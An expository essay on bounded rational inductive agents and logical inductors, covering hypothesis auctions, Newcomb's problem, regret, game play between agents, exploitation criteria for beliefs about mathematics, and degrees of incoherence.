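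In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, one hypothesis always recommends the sure ½ and promises ½. Every test of it pays exactly what it promised, so its record stays at 0, and a BRIA can reject it on only finitely many days. The BRIA's estimate is therefore at least ½ from some day on, and it has to earn at least ½ on average. The other option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the share of days on which the agent takes it must shrink to zero. The contradiction doesn't arise because the agent doesn't need to know what the other option would have paid.

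Oesterheld and colleagues show why hypotheses need to make promises: an agent that follows the psychologists' law of effect, repeating whatever has brought satisfaction, can end up favoring a worse policy. Suppose an agent can take 0.2 or 0.4 on odd days, and 0.6 or 0.9 on even days. One policy always takes the larger number. Another takes the smallest number above ½ if there is one, and otherwise the largest. If the agent happens to test the better policy on odd days and the worse one on even days, their averages are 0.4 and 0.6, so the worse policy looks better. A hypothesis that recommends the better policy can avoid this by promising 0.4 on odd days and 0.9 on even days, because the agent then receives the promised reward every time it tests the hypothesis. Testing at random would also remove the bias, but only if the rewards didn't depend on the outcome of the randomization.

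### Betting on digits of π

The same method leads a BRIA to bet sensibly on digits it can't compute. Suppose that on day t, one option pays the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π and the other pays a known amount, which alternates between 0.3 and 0.8. If nobody with the agent's resources can predict the digits better than chance, the agent should choose the digit when the known amount is 0.3 and choose the known amount when it is 0.8. This earns (0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 0.65 on average.

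If the agent is only banned from overestimating, it can still do anything. We then add the hypothesis that recommends the sure amount and promises exactly that amount. This hypothesis's record is always 0, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.3 and 0.8 on alternate days, and the agent must earn at least 0.55 on average. It could do this by taking the sure amount every day.

Suppose we also add a hypothesis that always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. The agent can reject it forever only if the hypothesis's record falls without limit, which takes infinitely many tests. But about half the tests give a reward of 1, because the agent can't predict the digits and so can't choose test days on which the digit is usually 0. The record therefore rises by an average of 0.01 per test. The agent has to stop rejecting the hypothesis, so its estimates must eventually be at least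 0.49 every day. Hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on raise this minimum towards ½.

The agent's estimates therefore average at least about 0.65, and its rewards must average at least that much too. Because it can't predict the digits, this is possible only if, on all but a vanishing share of days, it takes the digit when the sure amount is 0.3 and takes the sure amount when that amount is 0.8. It comes to act as if each digit had an even chance of being 1, without assigning a probability to any digit.

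### An auction for the right to decide

Oesterheld and colleagues show that BRIAs exist by describing an auction among the hypotheses. Each hypothesis starts with no money and gets a small allowance each day. In one version, hypothesis i gets 1/(n·i²) on day n. Every day, each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all the money it has if that is less. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.

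Suppose only two hypotheses are bidding. Hypothesis 1 promises 0.5 and always delivers it, while hypothesis 2 promises 1 but delivers 0.2. If hypothesis 2 has 0.2 left on day 100, it needs another 0.3 to outbid hypothesis 1. Its allowance on day n is 1/(4n), so it reaches that amount around day 332. It then wins, pays just over 0.5 and receives 0.2, which leaves it with about 0.2 again. It next wins around day 1,100, and it wins only seven times in all between day 100 and day one million.

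The agent can't overestimate for long, because whenever its estimate exceeds the reward, some bidder loses the difference, and bidders can lose only money they have received. In the first million days, the allowances add up to less than 24, so the agent overestimates by less than 0.000024 a day on average.

Coverage holds because each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit. A hypothesis can promise more than the agent's estimate only when it has too little money to bid its full promise, which means it has less than 1. It has then lost nearly all the allowance it ever received by failing to keep its promises, so its record falls without limit as the allowance grows.

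The agent only has to consider finitely many hypotheses on any day, since it can delay a hypothesis's first allowance. If each hypothesis takes time of order g(t) on day t, the auction takes time of order g(t)·q(t), where q can grow arbitrarily slowly. The agent can't be quite as fast as the hypotheses. If it were, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice each day, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would reject this hypothesis whenever the agent's estimate was below 1, but could never test it, because the agent would never choose the recommended option.

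The auction takes far less computation than the logical induction algorithm. Oesterheld explains to Filan that the auction only has to find the highest bid, while the market maker in logical induction has to search for a set of prices at which the traders' orders balance.

### Rewards a BRIA can count on

The argument about the sure ½ generalizes to a theorem about guaranteed payoffs. Suppose that on each day t, an efficient program can compute a number Lₜ and identify an option that pays at least Lₜ whenever the agent takes it. Then in the long run, the BRIA's average reward is at least the average of Lₜ. This protects it against schemes to extract its money. If the seller offered her two boxes every day, a BRIA would learn to do at least as well as if it walked away, so it wouldn't keep losing money. A BRIA also avoids taking 5 forever when it could take 10, because taking the 10 always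 yields the reward promised by the hypothesis that recommends it.

Two further theorems cover options with random or pseudorandom rewards. If an option's rewards are independent random draws whose averages an efficient program can compute, a BRIA earns at least those averages in the long run. The same holds for pseudorandom rewards, such as distant digits of π if no program with the agent's resources can predict them better than chance.

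These results explain why a BRIA takes one box in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is always right, taking one box always pays $1,000,000. The hypothesis that recommends this and promises $1,000,000 (scaled to lie between 0 and 1) has a perfect record. The agent must therefore average at least $1,000,000, which it can't do by taking both boxes for $1,000. If the predictor is right 99% of the time and its errors are unpredictable, the theorem about random payoffs implies that the agent still takes one box, because it must average at least $990,000.

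This agrees with evidential decision theory, but the agent never calculates a conditional probability. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that philosophers have not given a formal account of how an agent should assign the conditional probabilities that evidential decision theory requires in such problems. A causal decision theorist can object that the BRIA leaves $1,000 behind every day. This disagreement can't be settled from the BRIA's record, which contains only what each choice actually paid.

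### Regret and the best program

The most established standard for an agent that learns from repeated choices is *regret minimization*. The agent's regret after 1,000 days is how much more it would have earned by always following the best of a set of experts. Its average regret per day should shrink to zero, so that it eventually does at least as well as the best expert. The chess novice, for example, should learn to play at least as well as the grandmaster in the room.

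Calculating regret requires knowing what the other options would have paid, and the usual method treats these amounts as fixed whatever the agent does. This gives strange results in the Simplified Adversarial Offer. An agent that takes the sure ½ every day earns 0.5, but by this method the other option would have paid 1 every day, so the agent's average regret is 0.5. An agent that alternates earns only 0.25 on average. In hindsight it could have earned 0.5 by sticking to either option, so its regret is 0.25, which is lower than that of the agent that earns twice as much. No deterministic agent can bring its regret below 0.25 here.

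Regret can shrink to zero if the agent chooses at random and nobody can foresee the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues concede that artificial agents can almost always randomize this way, but object to making rationality depend on it. A program whose opponent knows its source code may have no way to randomize unpredictably. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that the seller of the boxes could watch for a coin toss and empty both boxes if she saw one.

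Their objection is stronger in a case where the agent can randomize freely. Let p be its probability of taking option A. Option A pays ¼ + p/2, and option B always pays p/4 more than A. If the agent always takes A, it earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because B would have paid 1. Minimizing regret therefore leads it to always take B, which leaves no regret but earns 0.25, the lowest possible average. A BRIA that chooses without randomizing learns to take A, because A pays 0.75 whenever the agent is certain to take it. This is a form of Newcomb's problem, so defenders of causal decision theory may prefer B, and Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers disagree about it.

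Another rival approach is Stuart Russell's *bounded optimality*, under which the best program is the one that does best in a given environment among all those a given machine can run. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a program that takes the sure ½ earns ½ and one that refuses it earns 0, so the program that takes it is optimal. There is no contradiction, because the designer compares programs instead of options. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) argue that one can construct programs and prove them optimal in this sense. They also define a weaker, asymptotic version that may be easier to work with.

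Such a program behaves well from the start, whereas a BRIA may behave badly for a long time. But the best program is usually hard to find, while the auction works for any sequence of decisions. Oesterheld and colleagues also point out that bounded optimality moves the choice from the agent to its designer, who may face the same paradoxes if someone predicts the design.

### Two BRIAs in a game

When two BRIAs play a game against each other, each is part of the other's environment. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a *folk theorem*, the usual name in game theory for a result showing that many outcomes are possible. A player's *guaranteed payoff* is the most it can secure with a single fixed action, whatever the other player does. If a pattern of play gives each player more than its guaranteed payoff, some pair of BRIAs converges to play arbitrarily close to that pattern. They also prove that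 every BRIA that considers at least the simplest hypotheses earns at least its guaranteed payoff in the long run.

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, and each can secure 1 by defecting. (Dividing all amounts by 3, the highest payoff, would fit them to the scale from 0 to 1.) Two BRIAs can cooperate in this game as follows. Both always estimate 1.5 and cooperate on 98% of days. On each remaining day, one player defects while the other takes some action to test every hypothesis that recommends that action and promises more than 1.5. The testing player receives at most 1, so the record of each tested hypothesis falls by at least 0.5. Both players average at least 1.96, more than they estimate. They therefore meet the criterion, although each decision aims only at that day's reward. Regret minimizers, by contrast, necessarily learn to defect.

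This shows that some BRIAs cooperate, but the construction relies on each player knowing when to punish the other's tests, which separately designed agents would not know. Oesterheld tells Filan that a BRIA playing an exact copy of itself will learn to cooperate, because any hypothesis that wins the auction by recommending defection also wins in the copy, and both agents get the lower payoff. Cooperation can break down if the hypotheses can make the two agents act differently, for instance by basing their advice on a pixel that only one agent sees. His own experiments, which used fairly simple hypotheses, mostly ended in defection. Another version of the paper derives a Nash equilibrium under different assumptions. The criterion alone is therefore little help in predicting what two BRIAs will do.

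### What the tests cost

A BRIA explores through its tests, but it needs less exploration than an agent that takes every action on a fixed share of days. It has to test only hypotheses that keep promising more than it expects, and the share of days on which it tests failed promises can shrink to zero, in which case the tests don't lower its average reward in the limit. In the choice between 5 and 10, once it takes the 10 and estimates its reward at the maximum of 1, no hypothesis can promise more, so it needs no further tests.

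Testing a hypothesis is riskier for an agent than for an inductor. Oesterheld points out to Filan that a market can test an unproven trader by letting it bet a tiny sum, which hardly affects the prices. One can also check someone's predictions without acting on them, but the only way to find out whether their advice to exercise more is good is to exercise more. If a hypothesis recommends something disastrous and predicts a high reward, a BRIA will sometimes have to follow it. The criterion concerns averages over infinitely many days, so it doesn't protect against a single choice that leaves the agent unable to continue.

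Tests can also mislead the agent in the same way as forced exploration. In Garrabrant's version of Newcomb's problem, where a market is the predictor, reliably taking the 5 earns 0.105 and reliably taking the 10 earns 0.010. Suppose a BRIA usually takes the 10 and the market can't predict its tests. Whenever the BRIA tests the 5, the market still predicts the 10, so the BRIA earns only about 0.005. Each test therefore lowers the record of a hypothesis that recommends the 5 and promises 0.105 by about 0.1, and the BRIA may reject that hypothesis forever. The theorem about guaranteed payoffs doesn't help, because taking the 5 guarantees only 0.005. BRIAs reliably take one box only if the predictor also predicts their tests.

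The agent's losses also depend on how quickly it finds good advice. If hypothesis i receives an allowance of 1/(n·i²) on day n, the 1,000th hypothesis would need about e^500,000 days to save up 0.5, a number with more than 200,000 digits. Until then, it can't outbid a reliable hypothesis that promises 0.5, even if its advice is the best available. Larger allowances would let it compete sooner but would also fund more tests of useless hypotheses. The theorems about average rewards set no deadline for a BRIA to do well.

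### Plans that take more than a day

A BRIA is also short-sighted by design. It should take a box that brings a high reward today even if doing so brings low rewards for the next 1,000 days, because only today's reward counts. If life comes in separate episodes, one can treat a plan for a whole episode as a single option. For other cases, Oesterheld suggests that hypotheses could promise a discounted total, in which a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes tomorrow and 0.81 the day after. But a hypothesis with a good 100-day plan would have to allow for the chance that a worse one outbids it on day 50.

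*The Hyena problem in long-term planning*, which came out of discussions with Sam Eisenstat, credits Oesterheld with solving the problem that an agent can't observe the results of actions it doesn't take. It then considers whether bidders could buy control of several days at once. If the owner never has to sell, a bidder that starts rich can buy very long stretches cheaply and use the steady income to keep all others out.

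Forcing the owner to sell to anyone who offers more than it paid causes a different problem. Suppose an action on day 1 leads to a coin toss on day 2 and a reward on day 3 of 15 for heads or 5 for tails. A sensible bidder should pay up to 10 for this reward. But on day 2, another bidder, the "hyena", can wait for heads and offer slightly more than the sensible bidder paid. If the sensible bidder paid 10, it gets about 10 on heads and 5 on tails, an average of 7.5. If it paid b, it gets back about (b + 5)/2 on average, so it breaks even only at a price of 5. The agent may then prefer another action that is worth only 6.

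Competition might solve this, since several hyenas bidding against each other would push the price after heads towards 15. Some older learning programs work in roughly this way. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) traces them back to John Holland's "bucket brigade", in which simple rules bid for influence, and to Eric Baum's Hayek machine. In the paper's own version, the "deep market", programs bid for the right to act at each step, again with bids limited by their wealth. The winner pays the previous winner, acts, collects any reward and then receives the next winner's bid. In equilibrium, each program should bid the value of the situation it is buying, including later rewards. In the example, the right to act would sell for 15 after heads and 5 after tails, so the first buyer could pay 10 and break even on average.

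This depends on the market reaching an equilibrium. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh don't prove an equivalent of the BRIA criterion for it, so it is unclear whether a long-sighted agent could have similar guarantees.

### From choices back to beliefs

A BRIA gives up the coherent beliefs that an inductor acquires. It estimates only the reward for what it is about to do, and its estimates may stay too low forever. For example, the two cooperating players estimate 1.5 and earn nearly 2. The criterion also doesn't require the agent's estimates for related bets to be consistent with each other.

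One could try to get probabilities from a BRIA by asking it to choose the highest price it would pay for a share in some statement. Oesterheld explains to Filan why the results would be weaker than an inductor's probabilities. For a series of fair coin tosses, the BRIA would learn to answer ½ on nearly all days, but it would also have to test hypotheses that recommend paying the full dollar. It would give every other answer infinitely often, though more and more rarely. An inductor's prices for the same series would converge to ½.

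Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that logical inductors could be used to construct BRIAs, provided the agent chooses its actions randomly or in a way that looks random. The agent would then take each action occasionally, which would settle conditional contracts that otherwise lapse and let traders correct bad estimates. They leave open whether a stronger BRIA criterion could imply the kind of coherence that logical inductors achieve.

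*The Hyena problem in long-term planning* suggests using both an auction to choose actions and a separate prediction market to supply the bidders with beliefs. The market would need to reward accuracy on questions that matter to the agent's choices rather than arbitrary ones. But if the auction relied too closely on the market, the old problem could return, because bets about actions the agent never takes would again go unsettled.

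## Whether resistance to exploitation is enough for rational belief about mathematics

A BRIA meets a standard for choices that asks little of its beliefs. The exploitation criterion is a standard for beliefs, and treating it as a complete account of rational belief about mathematics requires three premises:

- One can read a reasoner's probabilities as prices at which she will trade with anyone.
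- Prices are irrational if an efficient trader can exploit them, making unlimited gains at limited risk.
- Rational belief about mathematics requires nothing further.

Garrabrant and colleagues rely on the premises about prices and exploitation but do not assert the last premise. They claim only that their criterion "captures a portion" of good reasoning about logic. Their evidence is a list of 17 properties that various writers had wanted in a good reasoner. They designed their algorithm to have two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that it has ten more. That leaves five: running efficiently, directing effort to the questions a decision depends on, answering counterpossible questions sensibly, making full use of old evidence, and becoming certain of a general claim as more and more instances turn out true.

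### Bets that nobody settles

In the Dutch book argument, the bets eventually pay out. A bet on a digit of π does too, because the deductive process will one day list the answer. But a bet on a statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute never pays out. Suppose an inductor prices "Peano arithmetic is consistent" at 0.80. If the axioms are consistent, they can't prove this statement, so a share in it never pays anything. Anyone who cared only about cash would sell the share at any price above zero.

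The definition of exploitation avoids this problem by valuing a trader's holdings in every plausible world instead of counting its cash. A price of 0.80 then expresses a judgement about what the share is worth, and the bet is just a way to describe that judgement. One argument for this reading is that such judgements can conflict even if nobody ever pays. For example, if the axioms prove only "φ or ψ", a reasoner who sells a share of each for a total of 0.50 has given up shares worth at least 1 in every world the axioms allow.

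Some results in the theory don't depend on payouts. The trader who buys below 0.40 and sells above 0.60 profits in cash, whether or not anyone ever proves the statement. Other results depend on wealth that nobody could collect, which can have odd consequences. For example, Diffractor shows in *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* that constant prices always fail the criterion, even if they obey every law of probability.

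To see why, suppose there are new symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on that the axioms do not mention. There are 1,024 possible descriptions of which of the first ten are true, and exactly one is correct. The prices of these descriptions add up to 1, so at least one costs no more than 1/1,024. A trader goes through all such descriptions for longer and longer lists of symbols, and each day it sells what it holds and spends 1 on the next description. Because the prices never change, it always gets its money back and is never down by more than 1. But when it buys the description that costs 1/1,024 or less, it gets at least 1,024 shares, so it is ahead by at least 1,023 in a world where that description is correct. With 20 symbols, it is ahead by more than a million. Its gains in plausible worlds have no upper bound, so it exploits the prices, although it never has more cash than it started with.

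An inductor's limiting prices never change either, so they fail the criterion that the inductor itself meets. Diffractor took this as a sign that the criterion is too strong and suggested two ways to weaken it. One is to count a trader's gains only if the worlds in which those gains grow without limit have positive probability under some suitable measure. The other is to require that the trader's worth in some world tend to infinity instead of spiking occasionally.

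A commenter sketched an argument that the second change would not help. A trader could spend ½ on a statement φ₁, ¼ on "φ₁ and φ₂", ⅛ on "φ₁ and φ₂ and φ₃", and so on, choosing each statement so that a share costs no more than the amount spent on it. The trader would then own at least one share of each for a total of 1, and its wealth would grow without limit in a world where all the statements are true. An unpublished, weaker criterion does allow constant prices. Under it, roughly, a trader exploits the market only if it actually makes the money.

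### Which losses show a fault

Every reasoner loses to some bettor, so the premise about exploitation has to distinguish losses that reveal a fault from losses that don't. Under logical induction, only exploitation by traders that run in polynomial time counts as a fault, which sometimes gives strange results. A trader that needs n^100 steps on day n counts as efficient, although by day 10 it needs 10^100 steps, more than any computer could carry out. The rule also excludes a trader that needs 2^(n/1000) steps, which is only 1,024 steps on day 10,000.

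A more principled rule would be that a reasoner should not lose forever to anyone with no more computing power than she has, but no market can follow it. In a similar spirit, *thoughts on logical dutch book arguments* treats logical uncertainty as the problem of quickly predicting the result of a slower computation. The counterexample to the rule is again the sentence χₙ, which is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 0.5. A trader with as much computing power as the market can work out that price before it trades. If the price will be below 0.5, it buys one share, and otherwise it sells one. The order is fixed in advance, so it doesn't jump as the price changes. The trader gains at least 0.50 on each bet, and if it waits for each sentence to be settled before betting on another, it never risks more than 0.50.

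An inductor can therefore resist only traders weaker than itself. This makes the premise easier to accept, because someone who keeps losing to a slower opponent with no inside information is missing something she had the means to find.

The exact limit on traders' running time also matters less than it seems. In *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, a member of Garrabrant's group calls the choice of polynomial time "rather arbitrary" and shows how to get from one limit to another. If we keep an ordinary inductor's prices from only a sparse selection of days, those prices resist exploitation even by traders that run in exponential time, relative to a deductive process restricted to the same days. On the 20th day kept, such a trader might need 2^20 steps, about a million. If that day was originally day 2^20 or later, the trader takes no more steps than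 the original day number, so it is efficient under the original numbering.

The criterion of resisting exploitation sets a different standard of rationality for each limit on the traders' computing time. An inductor built to resist only linear-time traders learns fewer patterns than one built to resist polynomial-time traders, yet each is rational by its own standard. The criterion gives no reason to hold a particular person to one standard rather than another.

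### A lifetime of bad days

A logical inductor's beliefs can be badly wrong for any finite number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two computable sequences of prices differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. This is because a trader can win or lose only a finite amount on those days, and if its later orders depend on the changed prices, one can write the original prices into its program. An inductor could therefore price "1+1=2" at 0 and "1+1=3" at 1 on every day of an 80-year life, or about 29,000 days.

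One can reply that the criterion judges a method of learning, not the beliefs it produces on a given day, and that a particular inductor may do much better than the criterion requires. Garrabrant and colleagues' own algorithm limits every trader's gains from the start. The trading firm that combines all the traders never gains more than 1, and the traders in it can lose at most 2 between them. So no trader can contribute a gain of more than 3 to the firm. Trader k with a budget of b has weight 2^(−k−b), so its own gain is at most

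3 · 2^(k+b).

Suppose the third trader on the list waits for a proof of "1+1=2" and then buys a share on every day when the price is 0.97 or less, with its order shrinking smoothly to zero just above that price. It risks nothing, so a budget of 1 is enough, and it can gain at most 3 · 2^4 = 48. It gains at least 0.03 on each of these days, so there can be at most 1,600 such days. An inductor with 29,000 ruined days may exceed this limit. But the order of the list is arbitrary, and if the same trader came 1,000th, the limit would be more than 10^303 days.

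This argument limits the number of bad days but doesn't show when the last one comes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function f can give, for every theorem φ and every margin ε, a day f(φ, ε) after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε.

Suppose there were such a rule. To find out whether the axioms prove a sentence φ, a program could run two searches side by side:

- one for a proof of φ;
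- one for a whole number b and a day n later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is at most 1 − 1/b.

If φ is a theorem, the first search finds a proof. The second never finds anything, because the rule guarantees that the price is above 1 − 1/b on all those days. If φ is not a theorem, there is no proof to find, but non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price of φ below 1. If the limit is 0.93 and b = 20, for example, the second search eventually finds a late enough day on which the price is at most 0.95. Exactly one search succeeds, so the program always correctly determines whether φ is a theorem. No program can do this for axioms as strong as Peano arithmetic. If the axioms prove only truths about whole numbers, the program could even solve the halting problem, by taking φ to be the claim that some other program eventually stops.

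The proof applies to any computable reasoner whose prices approach 1 for theorems and for nothing else, so the lack of a deadline that covers every theorem is not specific to this criterion. A stricter standard could still set deadlines for narrower classes of questions. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how long an inductor computes each day and how quickly its prices converge, but leave measuring it to others.

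### Foreknowledge instead of learning

The criterion applies to prices together with one deductive process, so a program can meet it by having the right answers built in. Suppose a language has only ten basic statements, and the deductive process lists the answers to all ten on day 1,000. A program that contains these answers from the start prices every combination of the statements at 0 or 1. Before day 1,000, a trader can hold shares that look valuable in some plausible world, but only for finitely many days. After that, no trade gains or loses anything. So the program is a logical inductor for this process, although it learns nothing and uses no proofs. If the process had listed the opposite answer for the tenth statement, a trader could make the same profit from this program every day forever.

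A *universal* version of the criterion would rule this out. It applies to a rule that turns the proofs listed so far into prices, and it requires the rule to resist exploitation for every deductive process. The program with ten answers fails this requirement, while Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm meets it, because the algorithm works for every deductive process and uses only what the process has listed by each day. The theory therefore loses nothing by adopting the universal version, which arguably captures what made logical induction interesting.

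It also makes the dispute about constant prices less important. According to an unpublished result, proved mostly by Sam Eisenstat, a rule that meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one, possibly under some further technical conditions. The weaker criterion admits more inductors only if they can be tailored to a single process. Intuitively, a rule that uses only the proofs so far can't immediately assign the limiting prices, because the same proofs could continue in many different ways.

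### Inductors that disagree

Two inductors for the same axioms can disagree even in the limit. If the axioms neither prove nor disprove a statement, the criterion requires only that its limiting price lie strictly between 0 and 1 and be consistent with the other limiting prices. Suppose an inductor's price for the new symbol b₁ converges to 0.70. Swapping b₁ and "not b₁" throughout its prices and its list of proofs gives another inductor for the same axioms, whose price for b₁ converges to 0.30.

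It is unclear how far two inductors can disagree in this way. *Universal Inductors* leaves open whether there is always a positive constant ε such that one inductor's limiting probability for every string of 0s and 1s is more than ε times the other's.

Averaging two inductors' prices does not always work either. In *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*, only one of two inductors for Peano arithmetic has enough computing time to work out which sentences in a sequence are true. Suppose the weaker inductor can't predict the sentences and prices them all near 0.50, while the stronger one prices the true ones near 1 and the false ones near 0. Their average price is then about 0.75 for a true sentence and 0.25 for a false one. A trader can buy every sentence that costs more than 0.50 and sell every one that costs less, so the average is exploitable although neither inductor is.

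A subjective Bayesian will not be troubled by this. She already accepts that reasonable people can start from different probabilities, and if the axioms leave a statement open, there may be no fact about whether it is true. That is a good answer for b₁, but it is less convincing for "Peano arithmetic is consistent", which practically every mathematician believes and which is not a matter of taste.

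This statement is the generalization that, for every n, no proof with n or fewer symbols leads to a contradiction. As described earlier, an inductor comes to trust the instances but never becomes certain of the generalization, even in the limit. Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that confidence in a general claim should approach certainty as a reasoner sees all of its instances confirmed. Inductors lack this property because their limiting prices are spread over every world consistent with the axioms. Some of these worlds contain extra numbers larger than all the ordinary ones, and the generalization can fail for one of these extra numbers.

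Garrabrant and colleagues answer that no computable method can have this property and be coherent in the limit. Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that if a computable method comes to believe the true claims of the form "for every n, …", it will disbelieve true claims of the form "for every m there is an n such that …". A better criterion could therefore add Gaifman's requirement only by giving up something else.

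### Choosing what to think about

An inductor can meet the criterion while spending almost no computation on the question its user cares about. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A user might want the inductor to concentrate on statements that could imply or refute the conjecture, but the paper's algorithm has no obvious way to do this, and it works through its list of traders regardless of what the user wants to know.

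Someone who thinks rational belief requires nothing more than resistance to exploitation can reply that this is not a fault in the inductor's *beliefs*, because deciding what to think about is a choice, and a theory of belief need not cover it. That distinction is sound for a logically omniscient reasoner, who has nothing left to think about, but it is harder to maintain for a limited one. Two people with equally good computers might spend a year on different problems, one studying the mathematical claim her bank's cipher relies on and the other studying chess endings. Both may be logical inductors, but if the bank has to decide today whether to replace the cipher, only the first can give it a useful opinion.

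Garrabrant and colleagues suggest, in what they describe as a purely speculative idea, using an inductor to advise a separate program that decides how to spend limited computing time. The program would use a partly trained inductor to estimate which other facts are likely to bear on the question, and would sometimes decide that the time is best spent training the inductor further. It would need its own standard for making these decisions, perhaps one like the BRIA criterion. Good prices would not guarantee that it chose well, since the agent that takes $5 forever when it could take $10 also has prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

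### Measuring incoherence instead of forbidding it

Seidenfeld and colleagues concede that uncertainty about mathematics is incoherent and ask how incoherent it is. The classical standard does not recognize degrees of incoherence, so a reasoner whose prices are slightly inconsistent because she rounded them to ten decimal places fails it as completely as one who rounded to two.

Their measure divides the profit a bookmaker can guarantee by the amount at stake. Take the slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and suppose a reasoner who knows this prices the three outputs at 0.60, 0.70 and 0.20. A bookmaker sells her one share of each for 1.50. Exactly one share pays 1, so she is certain to lose 0.50. The amount at stake is the most she could lose on the three bets considered separately, which is 0.60 + 0.70 + 0.20 = 1.50. Her *rate of loss* is 0.50/1.50 = ⅓. If she had priced each output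 at 0.33, the bookmaker would buy all three shares from her for 0.99 and collect 1. She would lose 0.01 out of a possible 3 × 0.67 = 2.01, a rate of about 0.005.

One can also divide the guaranteed gain by what the bookmaker puts at risk. With the original prices, she does best to sell only the shares in 0 and 1. She receives 1.30 and pays out at most 1, so she gains at least 0.30. Her possible losses on the two bets are 0.40 and 0.30, so her rate of gain is 0.30/0.70 = 3/7. Selling all three shares would give her a rate of only 1/3.

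This approach can guide someone who can't yet repair her prices. Suppose another bettor asks her for a contract on "the output is 2" that is cancelled if the output is 1. The usual ratio gives a price of 0.20/(0.60 + 0.20) = 0.25, and Seidenfeld and colleagues' results imply that quoting this price does not increase her rate of loss. Ordinary conditioning can therefore make sense even for someone with incoherent beliefs.

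She can also become less incoherent by calculating. If a square is drawn inside a circle with its corners on the circle, a random point in the circle falls inside the square with probability 2/π. Someone who doesn't know the sixth decimal digit of π can start by spreading her opinion evenly over the possible values of this probability. That is incoherent, because 2/π is a fixed number, but she can still use Bayes' rule to revise her opinion as a computer generates points. In Seidenfeld and colleagues' illustration, 10^16 points make her more than 99.9% confident that the digit is 2. As the number of points grows, her degree of incoherence almost surely shrinks to zero. This is the kind of learning from computation that Savage had asked for, and it includes an estimate of the work involved, which the theorems about inductors do not provide. But it works only if the question can be turned into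 one about random samples.

### One question on one day

The standards differ most over a single price on a single day. Suppose that on day 50 a reasoner prices "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" at 0.10.

Whether her prices are coherent on the classical account depends on how much logic she has to know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the usual axioms require certainty only about the truths of propositional logic, which a truth table can verify, but some versions require it about all logical truths or all necessary truths. A price of 0.10 for the digit is coherent under the narrowest version but incoherent under the widest.

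Seidenfeld and colleagues can't use the rate of loss here, because the outcome is already fixed. If the digit is not a 7, the reasoner loses everything she pays for a share, so prices of 0.01 and 0.99 would both have a rate of 1. They divide the loss by the size of the bet instead, which makes the degree of incoherence the distance between the price and the truth value. For a price of 0.10, it is 0.90 if the digit is a 7 and 0.10 if it is not.

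Nobody can calculate this degree without knowing the digit, and trying to minimize it would be a mistake. Someone who gives the digit a one-in-ten chance of being a 7 expects a degree of 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.18 if she sets her price at 0.10, but only 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 if she sets it at 0. Minimizing the expected degree would therefore lead her to choose a confident guess over the price that nearly everybody considers reasonable. The measure reflects an inconsistency that the reasoner could have noticed herself in the case of the slow program, but only her ignorance in the case of the digit.

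| Standard | 0.60, 0.70 and 0.20 for the program's three outputs | 0.10 for "the digit is a 7" |
|---|---|---|
| Classical coherence, with certainty about all necessary truths | Incoherent | Incoherent |
| Degree of incoherence | ⅓ (rate of loss) | 0.90 or 0.10, depending on the digit |
| Exploitation criterion | Allowed on any one day | Allowed on any one day |

The exploitation criterion would allow a price of 0.99 for the digit on day 50 as well as 0.10. It rules out making mistakes like 0.99 forever, so a reasoner's whole sequence of prices can fail it, but no single price can. Oesterheld and colleagues think we can't ask for more than this, because they think no theory could determine the odds for one particular conjecture.

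Garrabrant and colleagues begin their paper by asking how far Zhang's bound on prime gaps supports the twin prime conjecture. Their criterion permits any answer on the day the bound appeared, including a loss of confidence in the conjecture. It constrains the answer only for a reasoner who meets many such bounds and later learns whether the conjectures were true. Someone who wants a probability sooner has to take it from a particular logical inductor, and that probability may depend on the order in which the inductor lists its traders.
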